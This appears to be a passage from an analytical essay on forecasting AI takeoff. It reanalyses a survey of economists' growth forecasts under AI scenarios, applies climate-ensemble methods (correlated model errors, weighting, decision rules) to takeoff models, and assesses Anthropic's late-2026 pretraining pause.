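| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
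| Median forecast of annual GDP growth for 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The probabilities concern which scenario a future panel of experts would choose, so they share some of the ambiguity of LEAP's question. The growth figures are averages for 2025 through 2029.

Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects slower growth than the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population and limits on energy, chips and data centre construction. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, according to Karger and colleagues.

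### Uncertainty and disagreement

To apply the law, Karger and colleagues needed a full distribution from each economist. They had asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. They fitted a normal curve to each set of growth percentiles, then worked out the mean and variance that the slow and moderate scenarios together must have for the economist's answers to be consistent.

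The economists' forecasts were combined in a linear pool despite its calibration problems, because the rules that correct those problems would have hidden the disagreement the study was meant to measure.

A draw from this pool involves picking an economist as well as a scenario, so each part of the variance splits again. One portion is the uncertainty that individual economists have about their own forecasts, and the other is disagreement between them. For 2030 GDP growth, the shares are as follows (the rows don't add up exactly because of rounding):

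| Share of variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

Most of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty. The disagreement column is the relevant one for the dispute with Cunningham. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about whether it will arrive.

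The result is similar for 2050, with 19.4% against 0.3%. For the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050, it is 39.7% against 0.2%.

Learning the scenario can also increase uncertainty, since the law of total variance guarantees a reduction in variance only on average. The standard deviation of 2030 growth is 1.49 percentage points overall, 1.36 if progress is slow or moderate, and 1.98 if it is rapid.

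### Reproducing the 5.1%

A reader can reproduce the between-scenario share from the published averages. The calculation below is a shortcut that Karger and colleagues do not use, and it treats the medians as means.

1. Combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Their average growth is (0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6)/0.86, or 2.33%.
2. Subtract this from the rapid scenario's 3.3%, which leaves a gap of 0.97 points.
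3. Calculate the between-scenario variance: 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² = 0.113.
4. Divide by the total variance, 1.49² = 2.22. The result is 5.1%.

The match is partly luck, since medians and means usually differ a little. Keeping the three scenarios separate raises the between-scenario variance to

0.386 × (2.0 − 2.47)² + 0.474 × (2.6 − 2.47)² + 0.14 × (3.3 − 2.47)² = 0.19

That is about 8.5% of the total. Merging scenarios can only lower the between-scenario share, because any difference between the merged scenarios becomes variance within the new one. The missing percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios therefore made the scenarios look a little less important, but not enough to change the conclusion.

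The same approach explains why disagreement about the scenario accounts for only 0.3% of the spread. A quarter of economists gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. But with a growth gap of 0.97 percentage points, raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth.

LEAP's February 2026 survey is consistent with this arithmetic. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

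Suppose the economists had disagreed about AI as much as possible, with 14% certain of rapid progress and 86% certain that it would not happen. All of the between-scenario variance would then be disagreement, but it would still be only 5.1% of the total, less than a third of the 16.1%. Even this could not have reversed the conclusion, because the growth forecasts are so close together. The conclusion depends instead on the economists' belief that rapid progress would add only about one point to growth, so that belief is what needs testing.

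### If rapid progress meant explosive growth

Some researchers expect far more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the whole world's output. Replacing the 3.3% with higher figures, and leaving the probabilities and the within-scenario variance unchanged, gives these results (again, not a calculation from the survey's authors):

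| Expected growth in the rapid scenario | Between-scenario share of variance |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 5% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 6.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 98% |

The last figure is probably too high, because nobody who expected 30% growth would be sure of it to within two percentage points. If the standard deviation in the rapid scenario were 15 points, the between-scenario share would be 74%.

Economists' disagreement about how likely each scenario is would become larger than their disagreement within scenarios if expected growth in the rapid scenario passed roughly 9% or 10%. This assumes that their probabilities for rapid progress vary as much as they do now and that their disagreement within each scenario stays the same.

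Changing the probability of rapid progress matters much less. If that probability were 50% instead of 14%, with growth still at 3.3%, the between-scenario share would be only about 8%.

Both sides could therefore be right about different groups. The published forecasts that Cunningham compares include models of full automation, while most of the economists in the survey expect modest growth regardless of what AI can do.

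Many economists may also not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks "things would go bananas". Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. But many economists gave specific reasons for expecting slow adoption, so a failure of imagination is unlikely to explain all of their caution.

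### The cap and the dropped respondents

Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance. Some experts had forecast much higher growth. The cap narrows the gap between scenarios, which seems to favour the paper's conclusion, but it also hides disagreement within the rapid scenario.

Suppose one forecaster in 20 expects 30% growth if progress is rapid, the others expect 3.3%, and all of them give rapid progress a 14% chance. Removing the cap would raise the between-scenario variance from 0.20 to 0.64 and the variance from disagreement within the rapid scenario from 0.3 to 4.7. Removing the cap would therefore strengthen the paper's conclusion if there were only a few outliers. It would weaken the conclusion only if many forecasters expected explosive growth.

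Dropping respondents is more likely to have biased the result. For some economists, no slow-or-moderate forecast was consistent with their other answers, so Karger and colleagues left them out of the decomposition. They report excluding 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, but the paper's detailed breakdown shows 6% to 16%, with 7% excluded for the question on 2030 growth.

The test tends to exclude economists whose forecasts depend heavily on the scenario. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 8% growth if it happens, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while forecasting 4% growth unconditionally, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.4 × (1² + 4²) = 6.8 to the unconditional variance, which is only 4, so the slow and moderate scenarios would need a negative variance. The economist probably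 just made the unconditional range too narrow, but excluding them removes someone who expects AI progress to have large effects. The test excluded 7% of economists, so this can't have moved the 2030 result far unless their forecasts were extreme.

### Scenarios that don't fix what AI can do

The dates in the survey are a bigger problem. The 2030 growth figure covers the five years up to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so much of the rapid scenario's most capable AI might arrive too late to affect the figure. More than a year of the growth period had also passed by the time the survey closed. Even someone who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could therefore reasonably give similar growth forecasts for all three scenarios.

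For the 2050 forecasts, which cover 2045 to 2049, the decomposition counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economic effects. For example, two economists can both assume rapid progress up to 2030 but disagree about whether AI then stalls or keeps improving for another 15 years.

One participating superforecaster, the blogger Bayesian Investor, disagreed with the others in this way. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives the blogger's forecast of 32% annual growth in the United States from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range from 11% to 85%. The median superforecaster in the main survey expected 2.5% for 2045 to 2049. The blogger's figures come from answers to LEAP's February survey, because no record of the blogger's answers to the main survey was available.

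Bayesian Investor gave moderate progress a 48% chance and rapid progress 49%, but expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in either case. The two scenarios differed only by a delay of a couple of years. The 32% forecast therefore doesn't support the 98% in the table above, which assumes that growth is explosive only after rapid progress. Under the decomposition, nearly all of the blogger's disagreement with the other superforecasters would instead count as disagreement about economics.

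Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have interpreted the same label differently. Each scenario combines progress in cognitive work with progress in robotics, and "rapid" could mean just past the boundary with "moderate" or far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor agrees that differences in interpretation were probably small for early 2030, but thinks they became large for later decades.

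The blogger also doubts that anyone can separate capabilities from adoption more than ten years ahead. If AI can found and run companies, those companies need not wait for existing businesses to change how they work. An economist who assumes adoption will take decades may then be making an assumption about AI's capabilities without realising it.

The survey is good evidence that economists expect modest growth by 2030 across the scenarios they were shown, but much weaker evidence that they would still disagree mostly about economics if they agreed on how AI would develop up to 2050. Testing that would require a survey that describes AI's capabilities in the same years as the growth it asks about.

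### Choosing what to branch on

How much of the spread lies between scenarios also depends on what the scenarios distinguish. Suppose the four combinations in this invented example are equally likely, and growth in each is certain:

| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | 6% | 2.5% |
| Slower AI progress | 3% | 2% |

For the same forecast, 32% of the variance lies between scenarios if a forecaster divides these futures by AI progress, 52% if they divide them by adoption, and 100% if they use both.

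Takeoff forecasters can use the between-scenario share to compare frictions when deciding which to drop from a tree. They should also calculate the share for combinations of frictions, because frictions can interact. In the example, fast adoption adds 3.5 points to growth when AI progress is rapid but 1 point when it is slower.

For this to work, a survey of takeoff experts would need to collect more data than Karger and colleagues did. If it asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in every scenario, analysts would not have to infer the missing distributions or discard respondents when the inference fails.

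## What an ensemble's spread does and does not measure

Splitting a forecast's variance shows where the spread comes from, but not whether it is the right size. Suppose four takeoff models forecast the same quantity and give 1, 2, 4 and 9 years. The average is 4 years and the standard deviation is 3.6 years. Climate scientists, who have had far more models to compare, have read spreads like this in four ways:

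| Reading | What has to be true | What the four forecasts would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-centred | Each model equals the truth plus its own independent error | 4 years, with a typical error of 1.8 years |
| One more draw | The truth comes from the same distribution as the models | 4 years, with a typical error of 4.0 years |
| Lower bound | Nobody can rule out any of the models, and there may be others | Anything from 1 to 9 years is possible, and perhaps more |
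| Collection | People built these models | Four groups got these answers |

On the truth-centred reading, the models' errors cancel, so a forecaster can get as close to the truth as they like by averaging more models. If the truth is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the models, it is typically as far from the average as they are. Adding models then helps to locate the middle of the distribution, but the uncertainty about the truth remains at least as wide as the distribution.

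Treating the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the models is a generous assumption, because it implies that the truth is no more unusual than a typical model. Even then, the four models' range of 1 to 9 years would miss the truth 40% of the time. The four models and the truth make five values, each equally likely to be the lowest or the highest, so the truth falls outside the models' range in two cases out of five. With 24 models, the figure would be 8%.

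The lower-bound reading comes from Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), who argued in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* that nobody can calibrate climate models for a state of the climate that has never occurred, so probabilities derived from an ensemble mislead the people who use them. In their view, an ensemble can only give a lower bound on the range of possibilities. That range can widen easily. In 2005, Stainforth and his colleagues varied a few parameters in a single climate model, and the warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from less than 2°C to more than 11°C across the resulting versions.

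Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, describe climate ensembles as collections of models from whichever groups happened to contribute, not models chosen to cover the uncertainty. Treating an ensemble's spread as only the range of results from such a collection requires almost no assumptions, but a forecaster can learn very little about takeoff from it.

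### How climate scientists tested the readings

Climate models also simulate the present, so researchers can check which reading fits. If the truth-centred reading were right, the error of the models' average would keep shrinking towards zero as models were added. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010) found in *Challenges in Combining Projections from Multiple Climate Models* that this error levelled off well above zero after the first several models.

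Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, tested whether the truth can be treated as one more draw from the same distribution as the models. They ranked observations among the models' simulations at many places on the globe. If the hypothesis holds, the observations should take every rank about equally often. The observations roughly did, and the ensemble was if anything slightly too wide. They concluded that climate scientists had good grounds for treating the ensemble as a probability distribution.

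This is the best reply to Stainforth and colleagues, though it doesn't fully answer them. Modellers could see the present climate while they were building their models, and an ensemble that brackets the present might still miss the future. But Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found that 14 of 17 older projections were consistent with later warming once corrected for the emissions the modellers had assumed.

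Takeoff modellers have nothing like this. The closest is the AI Futures Project's failure to anticipate the speed-up of November 2026, but that was in the run-up to takeoff, and one miss can't show how wide the forecasts should have been. For takeoff itself, the choice between the four readings depends on how people built the models.

### Shared ancestry and the effective number of models

Models built from the same parts tend to make the same mistakes. If n models have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent models:

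n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.4 here.

The one-more-draw reading turns out to be a special case in which the correlation is exactly 0.5. Every model's error is its distance from the same truth, so an unusual truth puts them all out in the same direction. A forecaster who thinks takeoff models' errors have a correlation of 0.7 should therefore expect the truth to be even further from the average than another model would be. The table shows the typical error of the average when the visible spread between models, measured by the standard deviation, is always one year:

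| Correlation between errors | One model | Five models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth-centred) | 1.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| 0.5 (one more draw) | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 0.7 | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |

Nothing in the forecasts themselves would tell a reader which row applies.

Researchers can estimate how correlated climate models are from the models' past errors. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) found that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) built a family tree of models from similarities in their output. Most models closely resembled their own predecessors, and some also resembled models from other institutions with which they shared code.

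Nobody can calculate the correlation for takeoff models, and 0.7 is only an illustration. But the models share equations and data, which makes a figure near zero hard to believe, and some are known to be based on others. The model that ronbodkin (2026) describes in *AI Takeoff* is openly derived from the AI Futures Model. It splits research taste into two skills, judging which small experiments will still work at full scale and judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in practice. In the model, AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast as at the first, because success is harder to measure. This one change moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. Without it, the forecast is within a month of the AI Futures Model's median of July 2027, as one would expect from a near copy.

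Shared data can produce agreement too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid 2028 and Lifland's was mid 2030, according to AI Futures Project figures, though both used the same equations. By November, all of the group's forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027. They converged because of one estimate, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. An error in the estimate would therefore have moved every forecaster in the same direction.

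### What agreement is worth

Agreement between models is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the models are more likely to agree on it if it is true than if it is false. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker concluded that climate scientists had not shown this for the ensembles of the time, so agreement alone didn't justify a significant increase in confidence.

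Agreement among models is weaker evidence when the models are not independent. Suppose a takeoff model has an 80% chance of predicting a software explosion if one is really possible and a 40% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who starts at 50% and sees one such prediction should move to 67%. If four such models all predict an explosion, the forecaster should move to 94% if they are independent, but only to 67% if they are copies of one model.

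Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) that when models share a causal core but differ in their other assumptions, their agreement can support that core, provided there is also independent evidence for its parts. Climate models share the physics of greenhouse gases, which scientists can measure in a laboratory. Takeoff models share Jones's research equation, but the evidence for it comes mostly from human researchers, and estimates vary a lot between fields. Lloyd's argument therefore gives some support to the idea that AI researchers would speed up progress, but much less to any particular rate of acceleration.

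Modellers can at least avoid counting relatives twice. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, use the weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the two constants set how quickly the weights change with these distances. The numerator is larger for models that match observations more closely, while the denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. Without observed takeoffs, the numerator is the same for every model, but a forecaster can still estimate the denominator by judging how similar the models are. If the AI Futures Model and ronbodkin's variant counted as duplicates and Davidson and Houlden's model as unrelated to both, the weights would be 25%, 25% and 50%.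 The real relationships are less clear-cut, but equal weights would give the AI Futures Model and its variant two thirds of the total only because the variant was published.

### Errors that every model makes

If every model omits the same source of delay, the models can agree closely and all be wrong. Suppose three models forecast takeoffs lasting 1, 3 and 5 years, and all of them omit a chip shortage that would add two years. The corrected forecasts are 3, 5 and 7 years, and the spread is still four years. If the shortage instead doubles the length of every takeoff, the corrected forecasts are 2, 6 and 10 years. The gaps between them double, but their ratios don't change, so the original spread still didn't reflect the shortage.

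The AI Futures Model and its descendant share an omission of this kind. As ronbodkin explains, both assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. This seems reasonable to ronbodkin for about two years, unless markets crash. A crash would make both models' forecasts too early, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

British climate scientists faced the same difficulty when they produced national projections in 2009. They estimated their main model's structural error partly from its differences with models built elsewhere, and widened their probabilities to match. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) objected in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* that such differences can't reveal errors that all the models share. The adjustment still helps because it accounts for errors that differ between models. A takeoff forecaster would have to add an allowance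 for shared errors by judgement, and it should cover errors in both directions.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd himself also expected it to be slower than it was. Pooling these groups' forecasts and treating their disagreement as the uncertainty would therefore have produced a range centered on too little progress.

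### Davidson's admission

In their paper, Davidson and Houlden allowed only a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning. A critic asked online why the gain couldn't be 300-fold or three-million-fold, and Davidson conceded that the simulated range for the limits of software was too narrow. He explained that this item stood for all the improvements nobody had listed, that the figures were various people's guesses, and that this part was especially ungrounded. He agreed that a much wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

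He and Houlden had estimated the overall limit on learning efficiency by adding up the low guesses for each source of improvement, then the high guesses. That gave 4 to 12 orders of magnitude above the human brain, and they cut the top to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between the efficiency of the AI at the start of the explosion and that of the brain gives the full range used in the simulation, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

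In their model, the returns to research effort, r, fall steadily to zero at the ceiling, so a higher ceiling lets acceleration last longer. The table gives the improvement in software, in orders of magnitude, before progress stops accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's range ends at 16, and the last column is an invented extension:

| Starting value of r | Ceiling at 6 | Ceiling at 16 | Ceiling at 30 |
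|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never accelerates | Never accelerates | Never accelerates |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |

Raising the ceiling allows much more progress in runs that start well above the threshold but has no effect on runs that start below it. The published simulation also gives zero probability to more than 16 years' worth of progress, because no run can pass the ceiling and the guesses for the ceiling stopped at 16 years. Adding more runs would not change that probability.

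Davidson didn't accept that this was a flaw in the model. He argued that the limits of software are very uncertain, and that a simple model with stated inputs lets other people substitute their own. This is a fair defence of building the model, but the critic worried that readers might take a Monte Carlo simulation and a 40-page paper as signs that evidence constrains the answer. Davidson had some sympathy with that, and said he would add to the paper that the results depended heavily on guesswork.

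His case fits the lower-bound reading well. The simulated spread shows that very different outcomes are possible, but two people's most extreme guesses set its upper end.

### Spread from an implausible model

The spread can't be read as a lower bound on uncertainty if the ensemble includes a model that people have good reason to reject. In the example at the start, removing the model that forecasts 9 years cuts the standard deviation from 3.6 years to 1.5. If that model is badly wrong, more than half of the apparent uncertainty comes from one group's mistake.

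Some of the latest generation of climate models warm by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubles. Other evidence, including temperatures in the distant past, makes warming that strong unlikely. In 2021 the IPCC therefore stopped relying on the raw spread of the models for its headline projections. *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) urged other researchers not to go back to simple averages of all the models.

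A forecaster can sometimes reject a takeoff model by comparing what it implies with what has already happened. For example, Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against models in which scarce compute is a severe bottleneck.

Being an outlier isn't enough reason to discard a prediction. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies made the fastest predictions and were only a little too optimistic. A forecaster who discarded their predictions as outliers would have made a worse forecast.

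### Getting out of model-land

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the models are perfect. Probabilities calculated there correctly describe the model's runs, but they can be treated as statements about the real world only if there is a reason to think model-land resembles it. The paper describes two ways to find such a reason.

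There are two ways to estimate how likely the real outcome is to fall within an ensemble's range. Forecasters can test the model repeatedly on outcomes it hasn't seen, as weather forecasters do every day, or experts can judge how far to trust the range. The IPCC took the second approach in 2013. About 90% of the climate models' temperature projections for the end of the century fell within a certain range, but the IPCC judged only that the real temperature was "likely" to fall there, which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. It therefore allowed up to about a one-in-three chance of a temperature outside the range, where only about one in ten projections fell.

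Takeoff forecasters can discount their models' ranges as the IPCC did. If takeoff lasts between six months and ten years in 90% of a model's runs, its developers could publish that range with a 70% probability and explain what might happen in the other 30%. Lifland's adjusted forecasts are a move in this direction. But the IPCC based its discount on decades of measurements and well-tested physics. AI experts have neither, and Todd found that they, like nearly everyone else, had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

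Defenders of ensemble probabilities reasonably answer Thompson and Smith that a probability is somebody's judgement on the available evidence, so weak evidence justifies a wide distribution rather than none. I think these positions are closer than they sound, because Thompson and Smith also want experts to assign probabilities to real events, but object to taking those probabilities directly from the models.

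### When the weights matter for a decision

A decision maker may not need an accurate spread. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if takeoff lasts less than a year. It pays off if the chance of that is above 10%. One model gives a 5% chance and another gives 60%. If w is the weight on the second model, the condition is

0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w > 0.10

which holds whenever w is above 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Someone who gives the fast model a weight of 15% and someone who gives it 90% disagree enormously about takeoff but should both pay for the precaution. The more a precaution costs relative to the harm it prevents, the more the weights matter:

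| Chance above which the precaution pays off | Weight the fast model needs |
|---|---|
| 3% | None |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 65% | No weight is enough |

The fast model needs a weight of 9% for a linear pool to reach the 10% threshold, and 22% for a logarithmic pool. Both weights depend on the models' estimates of 5% and 60%. If both models omit a friction that would halve those chances, the weight required in the linear pool rises to 27%. A forecaster should therefore compare the required weight with one they could defend, and leave some margin for errors the models may share.

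Robust decision-making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, reverses the usual order. Analysts start with a proposed policy, run it through many possible futures, look for those in which it does badly, and change the policy to do better there. Probabilities come in late, if at all. The analysts often measure performance by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result anyone could have had in the same future. For the $1 billion precaution, the expected regrets are:

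| | If the slow model is right | If the fast model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | $0.5 billion | 0 | $0.5 billion |
| Don't take it | 0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Taking the precaution has by far the smaller worst regret, and nobody had to weight the models. But with two options, picking the smaller worst regret always gives the same answer as putting half the weight on the lowest forecast and half on the highest. The midpoint of 5% and 60% is 32.5%, so the rule favours the precaution as long as it costs less than $3.25 billion. Adding a carelessly built model that gives a 95% chance raises that limit to $5 billion. An implausible model can distort the decision more under this rule than in a weighted average, where it would get a low weight.

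The method is more useful for finding better policies than for choosing between two fixed ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a policy that might suit people with very different models. Under this rule, companies could use an AI in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The rule would slow takeoff a lot if AI greatly accelerates research but change little if AI hardly helps, so sceptics of a fast takeoff would have less reason to oppose it. The group estimated the size of the effect in its own model, at its forecasters' median settings, but the basic argument would hold in almost any model in which AI speeds up research.

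Reporting each model separately is another way to avoid choosing weights. A government that sees 5% and 60% knows that the models disagree, which a pooled figure of 32.5% would conceal. But officials can then cite whichever number suits them. Also publishing the weight at which the decision changes, 9% in this case, lets them argue about whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

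### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the reasons were safety and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", given that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

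The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thought that a slight underestimate. Amodei's six weeks is the delay to one training run, whereas Lifland estimated the delay to the capabilities AI eventually reaches. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, and a run that starts in January can presumably use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime.

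The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also estimated the effect of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to develop the next one. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. In Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, two other researchers ran the same model:

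| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

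The results for waiting periods look consistent, since delays add up over successive models and superintelligence comes later than the Superhuman AI Researcher. This consistency is a useful check that both teams used the model properly, but it isn't independent evidence about takeoff because both used the same equations.

The estimate of "2 to 3 days" is also only a rough median, not the range of possible delays. Lifland warns that his estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are medians of wide distributions. The pretraining estimate relies on many of the same uncertain inputs, so the one-day gap between 2 and 3 isn't its margin of error.

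One reason to trust this estimate more than the model's dates is that a delay is the difference between two runs, one with the pause and one without. An error that shifts both runs equally, such as a wrong date for the Automated Coder, largely cancels out, but a mistake about how pretraining feeds into later research would not.

Suppose, as in Ord's stepwise version of the feedback loop, that each generation of AI must be complete before work on the next can begin. A six-week (42-day) delay to one generation then delays every later one by six weeks. That is about the longest delay a single pause could cause in a model like this, because the same events would still happen, six weeks later. Lifland's median delay is 5% to 7% of that maximum. A forecaster who gave the stepwise model a weight of 20%, and treated Lifland's median as a mean, would expect a delay of about ten days. The median of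 the combined forecast would probably stay close to Lifland's, so reporting only the median would leave out most of the stepwise model's effect.

The difference between three days and 42 hardly matters for judging whether the pause slows takeoff enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier argument that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and both figures fall far short of that, however the ensemble is weighted. But Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights before training began, and that depends on how much work Anthropic can finish in six weeks.
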